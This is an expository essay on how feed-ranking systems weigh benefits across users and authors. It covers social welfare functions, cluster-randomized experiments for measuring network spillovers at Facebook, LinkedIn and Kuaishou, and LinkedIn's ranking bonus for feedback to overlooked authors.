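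In *Measuring Economic Efficiency Using Inverse-Optimum Weights* (2020), Nathaniel Hendren instead treats the numbers as the cost of moving money between income groups through the tax system, an interpretation that does not depend on the government's motives. This interpretation doesn't transfer easily to feeds, because a platform has no comparable way to take some of Dev's gain and give it to Ingrid.

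In *Generalized Social Marginal Welfare Weights for Optimal Tax Theory* (2016), Emmanuel Saez and Stefanie Stantcheva argue that economists can also specify the weights directly, based on fairness considerations such as whether someone's income came from luck. A platform could similarly give no weight to the enjoyment someone gets from insulting others, but it would have to defend that judgment.

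### Giving more weight to people who have less

A social welfare function makes the weights explicit. Do, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2021), in *Two-sided fairness in rankings via Lorenz dominance*, proposed one that counts both the users who receive recommendations and the producers of the recommended items. For a feed, the producers are the authors:

$$W = (1-\lambda)\sum_{i}\psi(u_i,\alpha_1) + \lambda\sum_{j}\psi(e_j,\alpha_2)$$

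Here $u_i$ is the value user $i$ gets from a ranked list, where good items count more near the top. Author $j$'s exposure $e_j$ is the attention the author gets across all users' lists. The number $\lambda$ divides the weight between users and authors. The function $\psi(x,\alpha)$ is $x^\alpha$ for positive $\alpha$, $\log x$ for $\alpha = 0$ and $-x^\alpha$ for negative $\alpha$.

The two values of $\alpha$ control how much priority goes to people who have little. At $\alpha = 1$, an extra unit counts the same whoever gets it. At $\alpha = 0$, it counts twice as much for someone who has half as much, and at $\alpha = -1$ it counts four times as much.

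Each user's $u_i$ depends only on that user's own list, but an author's exposure depends on everyone's lists. If $\lambda = 0$, the separability argument therefore still holds, and changing $\alpha_1$ has no effect. Once the objective counts authors' exposure, some users have to see a slightly less appealing post so that a little-known author gets an audience, and $\alpha_1$ helps determine which users those are.

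The method that Do and colleagues use to find the best rankings shows how this works. It repeatedly sorts each list by a score, updates everyone's totals and sorts again. With both values of $\alpha$ at 0 and equal weight on users and authors, the score comes down to

$$\mu_{ij} + \frac{u_i}{e_j}$$

where $\mu_{ij}$ is how much user $i$ likes author $j$'s post. The second part is a bonus for the author, much like a Pigouvian adjustment.

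Suppose a famous author has an exposure of 50 and a newcomer has 5. A viewer would value the famous author's post at 0.7 and the newcomer's at 0.5. If this viewer is already well served, with $u_i = 2$, the scores are 0.74 and 0.90, and the newcomer ranks first. For a badly served viewer with the same tastes and $u_i = 0.5$, the scores are 0.71 and 0.60, and the famous author ranks first. The viewers who give up some value to help the newcomer are therefore those who are already better served.

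Do and colleagues judge rankings by a method from the study of income inequality. The method adds up what people have, starting with the worst off, and compares the running totals. If two people have 2 and 8 units, the totals are 2 and 10. If they have 4 and 6, the totals are 4 and 10, which are at least as high at every step. A ranking is Lorenz-efficient if no other ranking raises any of these totals, for users or for authors, without lowering another. Maximizing the welfare function always produces such a ranking if authors and users both have some weight and both values of $\alpha$ are below 1.

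One popular fairness rule gives each author exposure in proportion to how much users like the author's items. Do and colleagues prove that in some cases this rule leaves users worse off and makes exposure more unequal. When users are recommended to each other, as in dating, a rule that pushes hard for equal outcomes can reduce everyone's benefit to zero.

A welfare function that favors the worst-off can also greatly reduce the total benefit. Do and colleagues simulated friend recommendations for 13,000 Twitter users, each with at least 20 mutual follows. Users benefited both from the people they saw and from the people who saw them, so each user's list affected other users' benefits. Lowering $\alpha$ from 1 to −5 raised the total benefit of the worst-off tenth from 120 to 280, but the total for all users fell from about 17,000 to 6,400. The other nine tenths together lost about 67 units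 for each unit that the bottom tenth gained. Few people would accept that trade, and its size is not obvious from the formula.

Do and Usunier (2022), in *Optimizing Generalized Gini Indices for Fairness in Rankings*, set the weights by a person's place in line instead of by the amount the person has:

$$g_w(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, x_i^{\uparrow}, \qquad 1 = w_1 \ge w_2 \ge \dots \ge w_n \ge 0$$

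The arrow means the amounts are sorted from smallest to largest, so the worst-off person always gets the largest weight. With three people and weights of 1, 2/3 and 1/3, the amounts 2, 5 and 9 give a welfare of 8.3, while 4, 5 and 6 give 9.3. The second distribution scores higher even though its total is one unit lower.

The Gini index, the standard measure of income inequality, uses these same evenly falling weights. The number of slots fixes total exposure, so maximizing this function for authors is the same as minimizing the Gini index of their exposure. This isn't true for users, because their total benefit can change. A platform could lower the Gini index among users just by making the best-served ones worse off.

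Do and Usunier prove that every Lorenz-efficient ranking is optimal under some set of these weights, which is not true of the earlier formula. A designer can also target a specific group, such as the worst-off quarter of users. On music, film and Twitter data, with up to 15,000 users, their method gave better trade-offs than the alternatives. They expected this because their method optimized the criteria they used for scoring.

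Both papers treat estimated preferences as true preferences when they measure how well users did, so the experiments test the algorithms, not whether users were satisfied. They also assume that authors keep posting regardless of how much exposure they get. In the earlier example of an author who quits below four viewers, giving that author three viewers instead of two would look like an improvement, but the author would still quit.

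### Sellers, scarce items and authors who can leave

Research on multistakeholder recommendation extends the objective to sellers, drivers, employers and other parties. In *Welfare-Optimized Recommender Systems*, Heymann, Vasile and Rohde (2022) add the buyer's benefit to the seller's. If a phone is worth 300 dollars to a shopper and costs 250, the shopper gains 50 and the seller takes in 250. The sum is 300 at any price, so the system should recommend the item the shopper values most among the items they would buy. The price cancels out only because the model counts a dollar the same for both sides. The model also ignores the seller's costs. Heymann and colleagues tested it only on synthetic data, since real data do not show the most someone would have paid.

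When items are scarce, one user's recommendations can affect other users, even if no one cares what anyone else is recommended. For example, only one person can rent a given room on a given night. In *Pareto Efficient Recommendation*, Zhang, Zhang and Friedman (2017) look for allocations in which nobody can gain without somebody else losing. There are usually many of these, and some are extremely unequal. The weight given to each user determines which allocation is chosen. Zhang and colleagues chose to set every weight to 1, a sensible default, because they had no reason to prefer any user.

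*Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* frames these questions as mechanism design, the branch of economics that designs rules for people who have their own interests and private information. The designer first chooses a social choice function, which measures how good each outcome is given everyone's preferences. The designer then looks for a policy that produces good outcomes even though people may hide or misstate what they want.

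A ranking objective could maximize the sum of people's benefits or the benefit of the worst-off person. It could also maximize the sum while limiting how much anyone loses compared with a baseline. If the baseline for Dev and Ingrid is the feed each would get alone, Ingrid loses 3 units from arguments and Dev loses 0.5 from articles, so a limit of 1 would rule out the arguments.

Even a good function is hard to apply when it depends on private information. If a platform promises authors the minimum audience they need to keep posting, each has a reason to overstate that minimum. Asking for too much is risky, though, because the platform may decide it cannot satisfy the author at all. An auction would deal with exaggeration by making people pay for what they claim to need, but platforms often cannot charge for a place in the feed. Boutilier and colleagues present this as a research program,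 not a finished system.

### Ranking with later consequences in view

The methods so far add up benefits to individuals. Tabibian, Gomez and colleagues (2020), in *On the Design of Consequential Ranking Algorithms*, instead keep an existing ranker and add a cost for what its rankings lead to. Their ranker $p$ minimizes

$$E\left[c(\tau) + \beta \log \frac{p(\tau)}{p_0(\tau)}\right]$$

where $\tau$ is a whole sequence of rankings and of the changes in posts that follow them. The cost $c(\tau)$ could be the amount of misinformation at the top of the feed over time. The second part penalizes departures from the original ranker, $p_0$. A large $\beta$ keeps the new ranker close to the old one, and a small $\beta$ lets it change more to avoid harm.

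Because the objective covers a sequence, the ranker can account for the fact that a post at the top today will collect more votes and be harder to dislodge tomorrow. The formula has no weights for individual people. It uses the old ranker as a proxy for what users want now, so it carries over any imbalance between people like Dev and Ingrid that the old ranker already contains.

Tabibian and colleagues tried this on about 68,000 comments in 3,173 discussions from Reddit's Politics forum. They did not have Reddit's real ranker, so they used a simple one that mostly put the newest of the five latest comments first. In separate tests, they measured harm by an automatic score of the top comment's incivility or unreliability.

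The new ranker reduced both costs and changed the original order only a little, less than a simple rule that moved bad comments down did. But the experiment used archived comments, so putting a calmer comment at the top could not make the next one calmer. It showed that the method can move uncivil comments away from the top, but it could not test the later consequences the method is meant to improve. Tabibian and colleagues think the benefit might be larger with live users.

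### Implicit weights in shared models

Training AI models also raises the problem of deciding for many people at once. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) studies models trained on human feedback, in which labelers compare pairs of answers and the developer pools their choices. The paper proves that, under its assumptions, pooled training has the same average effect on people's welfare as picking a labeler at random for each question and copying that person's choice. Each labeler's implicit weight is therefore their share of the labels.

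Clicks and comments are also a kind of label, and Dev supplies many more of them than Ingrid. The proof does not directly cover a ranker that adapts to each viewer, but it suggests that the parts all users share will favor people who react often.

The main assumption is that each person's welfare is a weighted sum of measurable features. Wojtowicz and colleagues can then summarize everything a model does in a single vector $\psi$, which they call its impact. Person $m$'s welfare is $\theta_m^\top \psi$, where $\theta_m$ lists how much $m$ cares about each feature. This lets them define a participation externality, the effect on $m$ of including person $n$'s data:

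$$\Gamma_{n,m} = \theta_m^\top(\psi - \psi_{-n})$$

where $\psi_{-n}$ is the impact of a model trained without $n$. The idea carries over to the earlier example. Without Dev, the platform would choose articles and Ingrid's satisfaction would be 6 instead of 3, so Dev's externality on Ingrid is −3. Hers on him is zero, because the platform would choose arguments with or without her.

A designer can limit this kind of harm by maximizing total welfare under a condition for every person $n$:

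$$\bar\theta_{-n}^\top \psi \ge \bar\theta_{-n}^\top \psi_0 - b_n$$

The left side is the average welfare of everyone except $n$. This average may fall at most $b_n$ below its level under a reference model $\psi_0$. If the reference is the articles and $b_n$ is 1, the arguments fail the condition for Dev because Ingrid is the only other user and her welfare would fall by 3.

When the condition is binding for someone, the solution gives that person less weight relative to everybody else. With many people and equal weights, however, the correction for any one person is only on the order of one divided by the number of people. Among a billion users, it would barely reduce the weight of a single heavy commenter. Limiting the harm that one group does to another might be more useful, but Wojtowicz and colleagues leave this question open.

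They also analyze a floor under each person's welfare, which works in the opposite direction by giving extra weight to people who would otherwise fall below it. In data on 2,387 people's preferences between chatbot answers, the methods without a floor left some people worse off than if the model had chosen at random. A floor prevented this but lowered average welfare, and higher floors lowered it more. Most of this loss came from including a small number of people with unusual preferences, which reduced everyone else's welfare.

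Participation externalities measure how one person's data changes a shared model, not how a post affects the person it targets. A baker mocked in a post would be counted only if someone had recorded the baker's preferences.

### Objections to welfare weights

Most of these methods still need a measure of how well each person is doing, and engagement is a poor one. Do and colleagues acknowledge that platforms often see only clicks and likes instead of true preferences. A welfare function can make the error worse. Ingrid is quite happy with her articles but produces only 8 points a week, so a formula that gives priority to low scorers would treat her as among the worst off and take something from others to help her. A platform could use surveys instead, or at least compare each person's engagement with that person's own past. Surveys are noisy, though, so small differences between people should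 not carry much weight.

Even a perfect survey might not make people's well-being comparable. If Dev and Ingrid both answer 7, they may still have different amounts of well-being, and no experiment can directly settle whether they do. Both *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* and Do and colleagues acknowledge that their methods depend on such comparisons. A platform could avoid these comparisons by making only changes that harm nobody, but most changes to a shared setting harm someone.

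Many decisions don't need an exact comparison of one person's satisfaction with another's. The articles are the better choice for Dev and Ingrid unless a unit of Dev's satisfaction is worth more than six of hers, so someone unsure whether the right ratio is one half or three can still choose the articles. If the platform declines to compare people, it will launch whatever raises the average and still apply a ratio of 16, without having examined it.

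The question of legitimacy is harder to answer. Meta and X decide how much a newcomer's encouragement is worth against a viewer's boredom, though nobody elected them to do so. *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* calls the choice of social choice function "the elephant in the room" and asks who should make it. Economic theory does not supply a neutral answer. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that, outside simple cases, no rule for combining people's rankings of the options can meet a short list of reasonable conditions.

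Wojtowicz and colleagues concede that explicit weights concentrate power in whoever sets them. They reply that developers already set weights implicitly when they decide whose labels to use, and that explicit weights at least give people something to contest. This is a good argument for publishing the weights, but it does not give a company the authority to choose them. A company that publishes its weights can also still ignore every complaint.

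Letting users decide would give the decision more authority, but it brings back the problem of exaggeration. Wojtowicz and colleagues study one remedy, which is to settle each question by following the preference of a randomly chosen participant. Nobody can gain by overstating a preference under this rule, because it ignores how strongly people feel. For the same reason, a majority that barely cares can usually override a few people who care a great deal, and in the worst case almost all of the possible welfare is lost. Targets of abuse are often among those few, so a vote among users would probably need to guarantee them a minimum level of protection, which someone would have to set.

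## Measuring effects on other users at Facebook and LinkedIn

A platform can weigh effects on other users only if it has an estimate of them. Platforms usually measure a ranking change with an A/B test, in which they give the new ranker to a random group of users, leave everyone else on the old one, and compare the two groups. This comparison gives inaccurate results when the groups affect each other.

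*A Method for Measuring Network Effects of One-to-One Communication Features* (Saint-Jacques, Sorenson and colleagues, 2019) describes an extreme case in which a messaging feature makes everyone on the platform send twice as many messages as soon as one person has it. A test comparing users with and without the feature shows no difference because both groups double their messages, so the company may drop a feature that would have doubled messaging.

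An ordinary A/B test assumes that each person's outcome depends only on their own treatment. Network interference breaks this assumption, and it is common in feeds because people see what their contacts comment on and reshare.

### A launch worth 3 that tests as 2

Suppose a new ranker leads each user who has it to make 2 more visits a week. It also makes people comment more, which brings their friends back. A user whose friends all have the new ranker makes 1 further visit, and a user with half as many such friends makes half a visit:

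$$Y_i = a + 2Z_i + 1\cdot\rho_i$$

Here $Y_i$ is user $i$'s number of visits, $a$ is the usual number, $Z_i$ is 1 for users with the new ranker and 0 for the rest, and $\rho_i$ is the share of user $i$'s friends who have it. The company wants to know the average number of visits if everyone has the new ranker, minus the average if nobody does. This difference is the test's estimand, the quantity it should estimate, and it equals 2 + 1 = 3.

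| Comparison | Extra visits with new ranker | Extra visits with old ranker | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of users, chosen individually | 2 + 0.5 = 2.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Half of the clusters | 2 + 0.8 = 2.8 | 0.2 | 2.6 |
| Everyone against no one | 2 + 1 = 3.0 | 0 | 3.0 |

If the company assigns the new ranker by tossing a coin for each user, about half of each user's friends get it. Both groups therefore make the same extra half visit, so comparing them doesn't detect it.

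The company can instead divide users into clusters of friends and toss a coin for each cluster. Suppose 60 percent of all friendships are within clusters. A user in a treated cluster then has about 80 percent of her friends treated, made up of the 60 percent in her own cluster and about half of the other 40 percent. A user in an untreated cluster has about 20 percent treated. The difference is 60 percentage points, so the test recovers 60 percent of the spillover. Pouget-Abadie, Saint-Jacques and colleagues (2019), in *Testing for arbitrary interference on experimentation platforms*, prove the general result for this model that, with many clusters, the estimate is the direct effect plus the spillover times the average share of friends inside a user's own cluster.

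An ordinary test can also overestimate the effect of a launch. If the spillover were −1, the coin tosses would still give an estimate of 2 added visits, but a full launch would add only 1.

### Testing for any interference

In *Graph cluster randomization*, Ugander, Karrer and colleagues (2013) count a user as "network exposed" to a treatment if the user responds just as they would if everyone had it. If this requires all of a user's 20 friends to have the new ranker, the chance is about one in a million when a separate coin toss assigns each user. Assigning whole clusters of connected users together makes it far more likely. This gives the exact effect of a launch if no effects cross from one cluster to another, even if users affect each other within a cluster.

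LinkedIn wanted to know whether its ordinary tests had a problem in the first place. Saveski, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Network Effects*, ran both kinds of test at once on different parts of the network. They then took the difference:

$$\Delta = \hat\tau_{\text{individual}} - \hat\tau_{\text{cluster}}$$

Without interference, both estimates measure the same quantity, so $\Delta$ should be close to zero. This is true whatever form interference might take, so the researchers did not need a model of how effects spread between users. However, they had little chance of detecting interference unless the clusters contained a large share of the links between users. In the example, $\Delta$ is −0.6 when clusters contain 60 percent of friendships and −0.2 when they contain 20 percent. LinkedIn's clusters contained between 21 and 36 percent of links, depending on the number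 of clusters.

The team tested two changes to feed ranking in 2016 and counted the visits in which users actively engaged with the feed. The first test covered 20 percent of LinkedIn's users for two weeks and found no significant interference (p = 0.42). The second covered 36 percent of users for four weeks. On a rescaled measure, the effect was 0.21 with individual randomization and 0.54 with cluster randomization (p = 0.048).

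This evidence is weaker than it looks. The second result became significant only after the team subtracted each user's earlier activity to reduce noise. Before that, p was 0.26. The published figures are also inconsistent, since a difference of 0.33 with a standard deviation of 0.57 would give a p-value of about 0.57. Pouget-Abadie and colleagues report what seems to be the same result, with figures that imply a p-value of about 0.05, but they date the test to August instead of November and give a different number of clusters. Interference in LinkedIn's feed is very plausible, but these two tests give only a weak indication of its size.

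### Facebook's mixed experiments

Facebook turned the same comparison into a routine tool. In the mixed experiments that Karrer, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Network experimentation at scale*, describe, one part of the test population gets individual randomization and another gets cluster randomization. Their basic quantity is $\mu(w,r)$, the expected outcome of a random user. The new version is $w=1$ and the old one $w=0$, while $r$ is 1 for cluster randomization and 0 for individual. Two differences matter most:

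$$\mu(1,1)-\mu(0,1) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mu(1,1)-\mu(1,0)$$

The difference on the left is the cluster estimate of a launch's effect, which is exact only if effects stay inside clusters. The difference on the right compares people who all have the new version but differ in how many of their contacts have it, so it would be zero without interference.

One mixed experiment tested a new way to reply to Stories, Facebook's short-lived photo and video posts. Viewers could previously scroll through a row of emojis. The new design showed a single thumbs-up or heart beside the text box, and viewers had to tap it to see the other emojis. Facebook clustered people by their past interactions on Stories and ran the test for two weeks. The margins in the table are 95 percent confidence intervals.

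| Outcome | Individual randomization | Cluster randomization |
|---|---|---|
| Emoji replies sent | −23.6% ± 0.2 | −23.8% ± 0.7 |
| Text replies sent | +11.8% ± 0.2 | +11.1% ± 0.6 |
| Emoji replies received | +0.7% ± 2.4 | −6.4% ± 0.9 |
| Text replies received | −0.1% ± 0.3 | +2.0% ± 0.6 |
| Authors who got any feedback | −0.21% ± 0.08 | −1.16% ± 0.21 |
| Authors active each day | −0.17% ± 0.07 | −0.25% ± 0.18 |

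The two methods give similar results for what viewers did, but only cluster randomization shows a clear change in the replies authors received. With individual randomization, every author heard from some viewers with the old design and some with the new one.

Even the cluster figures are too small. Every reply received is also a reply sent, so after a full launch, emoji replies received would have to fall by roughly 24 percent, the same as those sent. The test found a drop only about a quarter as large, because only about 40 percent of interactions took place within its clusters and authors in both groups still received replies from viewers in the other.

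The loss of active authors is less certain. Karrer and colleagues describe the effects on authors under individual randomization as not significant, but the interval for daily active authors excludes zero. The new design may have slightly changed people's own posting, regardless of the replies they got. In the direct comparison between people who all had the new design, the estimated additional loss was 0.18 percent, give or take 0.14. This effect is small, and individual randomization detected about two thirds of the 0.25 percent fall measured with clusters.

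In the other case study, individual randomization overestimated the effect. In Facebook's section for job advertisements, the team moved jobs with few applications up the list, hoping that employers who heard from someone would advertise again. With individual randomization, applications to jobs that had none so far rose by 71.8 percent. Part of the measured increase arose only because users with the new ranking applied to these jobs first, so when users with the old ranking applied to the same jobs, their applications no longer counted as going to jobs without any.

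Facebook then randomized by commuting zone, since people mostly apply for jobs near home. The increase was 49.7 percent. A job's chance of getting any application rose by 14.1 percent, and an employer's chance of posting another job rose by 17.0 percent. The rise in employers posting again is the spillover the team was hoping for, but its interval is wide, from about 1 to 33 percent.

Karrer and colleagues chose these two cases as illustrations. They expect many of Facebook's product changes not to need a cluster test.

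### Treating the contacts and measuring the person

LinkedIn's network is so dense that effects spill heavily between large clusters. When the company divided it into 10,000 equal clusters, about 80 percent of an average member's connections fell outside the member's own cluster. In *Using Ego-Clusters to Measure Network Effects at LinkedIn*, Saint-Jacques, Varshney and colleagues (2019) instead built many small clusters, each consisting of one person, the ego, and that person's contacts. They randomly chose whether each ego's contacts, as a group, got the new ranker, and analyzed results only for the egos.

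If all egos have the same ranker, the comparison gives the pure spillover:

$$Y_i(Z_i, \text{all contacts treated}) - Y_i(Z_i, \text{no contacts treated})$$

In the earlier example this is 1. If each ego gets the same ranker as their contacts, the comparison gives the total effect, which is 3. Both estimates assume that only direct contacts matter, which is false when a reshare reaches someone through a friend of a friend.

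LinkedIn first tried the method on a ranker that looked bad in an ordinary test. Viewers' overall interactions with the feed fell by 12 percent and their engagement by 5 percent, though they liked, commented and reshared 16 percent more. The ego test then kept about 80,000 people on the old ranker and changed only their contacts' feeds. Of these people, those whose contacts had the new ranker engaged 3.1 percent more (p = 0.03). Saint-Jacques and colleagues conclude that it can be worth sacrificing some direct engagement to get people to share more. If the two engagement figures measure the same thing, though, the gain offsets only part of the 5 percent loss.

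Another test compared two rankers whose posts were equally likely to be reshared but drew different amounts of engagement afterward. Viewers shared equally with both, so an ordinary test showed no difference. Their contacts' likes, comments and reshares rose by 7 percent, with a p-value of 0.1. LinkedIn tells its staff to take p-values below 0.1 seriously because these tests have few egos. That is a loose standard for a company that can run dozens of these tests a year, since about one in ten tests of a change with no effect would pass it.

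### Tighter clusters in 2026

*Towards Reliable Social A/B Testing* (Min, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives a particularly clear comparison of individual and cluster randomization. Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform, used both in parallel to test changes that encouraged people to share videos. The clustering method groups people who interact with each other but limits the size of each cluster. It sorted about 370 million users into 73,340 clusters, and the two tests covered a 2 percent sample of users.

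The number of shares rose by 7.8 percent with individual randomization and by 26.6 percent with cluster randomization. The proportion of people who shared anything rose by 5.0 percent and 14.8 percent, respectively. The increases were probably smaller with individual randomization because people who receive a video often send one back, and many of these replies came from the comparison group.

Min and colleagues call their clusters "spillover-contained", and 90 percent of shares among members of the two test groups stayed within one group. That figure excludes shares with everyone else on the platform. Only 44.7 percent of all shares stayed inside a cluster, so the effect of a full launch could well be larger than 26.6 percent.

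At LinkedIn, effects on other users are difficult to measure because popular authors share viewers. *Scalable Network-Aware Experiment Design for Two-Sided Marketplaces* (Su and Yan, 2026) measures this problem by a loss rate, the share of an author's audience that ends up in the wrong group. The overall loss rate was 30.0 percent with the previous method. Removing every author with a loss rate above 20 percent eliminated 85 percent of the authors but lowered the overall rate only to 28.7 percent, because the removed authors' viewers were still reading the remaining authors.

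The new method removes a few of the worst authors, reassigns their viewers to the remaining authors, and repeats. After five rounds, the loss rate was 17.5 percent, and 83 percent of the authors remained in the sample. For job advertisements, Su and Yan also grouped employers who attract the same applicants. This cut the loss rate from 15.3 to 6.7 percent, although it was about 16 percent in the live test, which used different network data.

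Su and Yan also correct for the leakage that remains. If a share $L$ of each group's audience is in the wrong group, the groups differ by only $1-2L$ of the full treatment. A loss rate $L$ of 30.0 percent leaves 40 percent of the effect, so the analyst multiplies the result by 2.5. At 17.5 percent, the multiplier is about 1.5. The correction assumes that every treated viewer adds the same amount to the effect, so it will be off if an author cares much more about the first comment than the tenth.

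LinkedIn used these methods in a two-week test of a feed ranker that encouraged feedback to authors and a one-week test of job rankings. The first showed a statistically significant benefit to authors and the second to employers, but Su and Yan do not publish the sizes of these effects.

### The price of a cluster test

Cluster tests need many people. LinkedIn's original ego design treated 10 million members to measure about 200,000 egos, or about 50 members per ego. *Ego Group Partition* (2024) names low statistical power as a main limitation of the design. In Facebook's jobs experiment, the margin of error was 3.5 times as wide with commuting zones as with individuals. Closing that gap would take about 12 times as many zones, but there are fewer than 20,000 worldwide. Nandy, Venugopalan and colleagues, also at LinkedIn, point out that power falls further as the network linking authors and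 viewers becomes denser.

Analysts can recover some precision by adjusting for how people behaved before the test. At Kuaishou, this removed 94 percent of the variance in an estimate of user retention. The p-value on day 28 fell from 0.48 to 0.048, which is only just significant.

Larger clusters contain more of the links, but there are fewer clusters, so a platform has to trade bias against noise. It could try to extrapolate from leaky clusters with the simple model above. In LinkedIn's second feed test, about 21 percent of links were inside clusters, so the estimated effect of a full launch would be 0.21 + 0.33/0.21 ≈ 1.8. That is more than eight times the ordinary estimate, and nearly all of it comes from multiplying a very noisy difference, 0.33, by about five.

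Clusters also become outdated as people make new contacts. Su and Duan (2023), in *Improving Ego-Cluster for Network Effect Measurement*, estimated that for one set of clusters the loss rate would rise from 17 to about 22 percent within 14 days. LinkedIn's guidance in 2019 was never to use clusters more than a month old, and Saint-Jacques and colleagues thought the method poorly suited to tests of several months. This rules out the long tests needed to detect authors who give up gradually. Cluster tests also compete with other experiments for users, so Su and Duan had to stop one after three weeks.

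*Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) argues that many near-zero results from academic social media experiments may come from downward bias, since even the large collaborations between companies and academics randomized individuals. Outside researchers who re-rank feeds with a browser extension face the same difficulty, because few of a participant's friends will be in the study. The argument is reasonable for effects that spread between friends, but it does not hold everywhere, as Facebook's job advertisements show, and it does not show how large the missing effect is.

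All of these designs also need a record of who affects whom. The baker Maya's friends mock may have no account and no logged connection to any of them. No cluster would then include him, and the test would count their mockery as engagement.

### From a whole launch to a single post

A cluster test compares two complete rankers, so it measures the average effect of moving millions of posts. But to use a spillover term, the ranker needs a separate number for each post and viewer, such as how much Maya's neighbor would gain if she saw his bicycle post tonight.

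The Stories experiment shows how little we can learn about individual effects from a launch-level result. Emoji replies fell by 6.4 percent, text replies rose by 2.0 percent, and active authors fell by 0.25 percent. Suppose authors' activity depends only on the replies they receive. If text replies have no influence, a 1 percent drop in emoji replies reduces active authors by 0.04 percent. If a 1 percent rise in text replies increases active authors by 0.1 percent, the same drop in emoji replies must reduce them by 0.07 percent. The results are consistent with both possibilities. Another test that changed the two kinds of reply in different proportions could separate their effects, but it would still measure only averages.

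An average effect is not much use for ranking. Suppose a test shows that each extra comment leads, on average, to 0.05 more posts by the author. Adding the same bonus for every predicted comment just raises the weight on comments, which Facebook had already tried in 2018. The effect might be 0.10 for newcomers and zero for established authors, so the ranker has to distinguish between the two groups.

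Messages are an easier case because each has one sender and one recipient. At LinkedIn, Saint-Jacques and colleagues sorted messages by whether the sender, the recipient, both or neither had the new feature. They estimated the effect of a full launch by comparing messages between two treated people with messages between two untreated people, assuming that the test did not affect the latter. Across experiments that treated half of users, the average estimated effect was 1.56 percent, compared with 1.0 percent by the usual method. For a green dot that showed who was online, the estimates were 4.4 percent and 2.3 percent, respectively. This method measures effects on pairs of people, but each result is still an average over all pairs of one type. Feed posts are harder because many viewers, with and without the new ranker, respond to the same post.

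Platforms also try to estimate these effects with prediction models. LinkedIn's ranking term for feedback to authors, for example, uses a model of how likely each author is to post again after one more reaction. LinkedIn also tracks viewers' feedback to authors with a "creator love" metric and uses it to infer how the authors will respond. Su and Duan say that such metrics are easy to use but much less accurate than cluster experiments, because an author's response does not grow in proportion to the feedback. In their three-week test, the metric rose by 5 percent, but the number of different people posting did not measurably change.

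Models that learn from ordinary activity logs can also give badly biased estimates of social influence, because connected people tend to be similar and to be exposed to the same outside events (Taylor and Eckles, 2017, *Randomized experiments to detect and estimate social influence in networks*). For example, two friends who both post more during the World Cup may look as if they encouraged each other.

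A platform could get better training data by giving small random boosts to some posts. Authors would then receive a little more or less feedback by chance, and the platform could estimate the effects of a first comment and a tenth across millions of authors. Facebook did something similar when it used experiments with extra likes and comments to set its points.

Cluster tests could then check the model. The platform would add up the predicted spillovers for the posts that a new ranker moved and compare the sum with the measured effect. A match would be encouraging but not conclusive, because predictions that are too high for popular authors and too low for newcomers can still give the right total. Comparing the sums separately for each group of authors would be a better test. LinkedIn already estimates effects by authors' tenure, activity and network size, so it has much of what it would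 need.

A stricter check would compare two versions of the ranker in an ego-cluster test. One would add the model's bonuses to the posts they belong to, and the other would shuffle the same bonuses among posts at random. If authors did no better with the real bonuses, the model would be no better than chance at picking which authors to encourage. The test would have to be very large, because LinkedIn's original ego design could reliably detect a change of about 1.5 percent in visits, and the benefit of sending a comment to the right author instead of a random one may be much smaller.

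## LinkedIn's term for feedback to authors

In 2018 LinkedIn began to give posts extra points if the viewer was likely to respond and the response was likely to encourage the author. Its engineers have published the formula, two ways of estimating how much an author gains from feedback (likes, comments and reshares), and test results for both.

### Authors who heard nothing

Feedback on LinkedIn was growing by more than 50 percent a year at the time, but LinkedIn warned in a post quoted by Social Media Today that the top 1 percent of authors were close to getting all of the growth. Most authors who got little feedback were "receiving less than ever". According to Packt Hub, the number of authors who got no response was rising.

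The old ranker contributed to this. If many people had liked a post, the ranker predicted that the next viewer would like it too and showed it to more people, who added more likes. Each prediction could be quite accurate, but the ranker gave a famous author's thousandth like the same weight as a colleague's first. Some members complained that viral posts were crowding out posts by people they knew.

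LinkedIn worried that authors who heard nothing would stop posting, which would leave their contacts with less to read.

### The score and the 2018 formula

Tu and colleagues give the score of a post as

$$S = \alpha V + (1-\alpha)\,F\,C$$

where $V$ is the expected value of the post to the viewer, $F$ is the probability that the viewer will give feedback, and $C$ is the author's gain from one more piece of feedback. The number $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, divides the weight between viewer and author. Ranking by this sum is equivalent to maximizing value to viewers while guaranteeing authors a certain total gain. A larger guarantee means a smaller $\alpha$.

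The difficult part is $C$. In 2018 LinkedIn used a rule of thumb, which makes the gain fall exponentially with the feedback the author can already expect:

$$C = e^{-E(a)}$$

An author who expects no feedback has a $C$ of 1. With one expected reaction it is 0.37, and with five it is 0.007.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that $\alpha$ is 0.8 and a viewer has two candidate posts, one by an overlooked author and one by a popular author.

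| | Overlooked author | Popular author |
|---|---|---|
| Value to the viewer, $V$ | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| Chance of feedback, $F$ | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Expected feedback, $E(a)$ | 0 | 5 |
| Author's gain, $C$ | 1 | 0.007 |
| Viewer's part of the score | 0.240 | 0.256 |
| Author's part of the score | 0.020 | 0.0002 |
| Score | 0.260 | 0.256 |

The overlooked author's post ranks first, although the viewer would slightly prefer the other post and is more likely to respond to it. But the score drops steeply as the author's predicted number of reactions rises. If the prediction were even half a reaction on average, the post would score 0.252 and rank below the other one.

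Multiplying by the chance of feedback gives viewers some protection, because a post that nobody wants to respond to gets almost no bonus, however neglected its author is. Packt Hub reports that LinkedIn also considered post quality, so that the new term would not fill feeds with spam.

The formula uses the same curve for everyone. Someone who posts every Monday regardless of the response gets the same bonus as someone who is about to stop posting, if both expect the same amount of feedback.

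### Predicting who will post again

LinkedIn's later model tries to tell such authors apart. It estimates each author's feedback sensitivity, using a month of data on about 100 million active users. From a person's recent feedback, profile, network size and activity, the model predicts the probability of at least one post in the next week, with and without one more reaction. If that reaction raises the probability from 10 to 13 percent, the author's sensitivity is 0.03. These estimates are noisy for people who rarely post, so the team fits a smooth curve to each person's estimates:

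$$C_i = e^{\tau_i E(a_i) + b_i}$$

Here $b_i$ sets the gain for author $i$ when no feedback is expected, and $\tau_i$, normally negative, sets how fast the gain falls as expected feedback rises. The 2018 formula is the special case in which $\tau_i$ is −1 and $b_i$ is 0 for every author. LinkedIn computed the two numbers in advance each day, and the ranker combined them with a fresh estimate of expected feedback.

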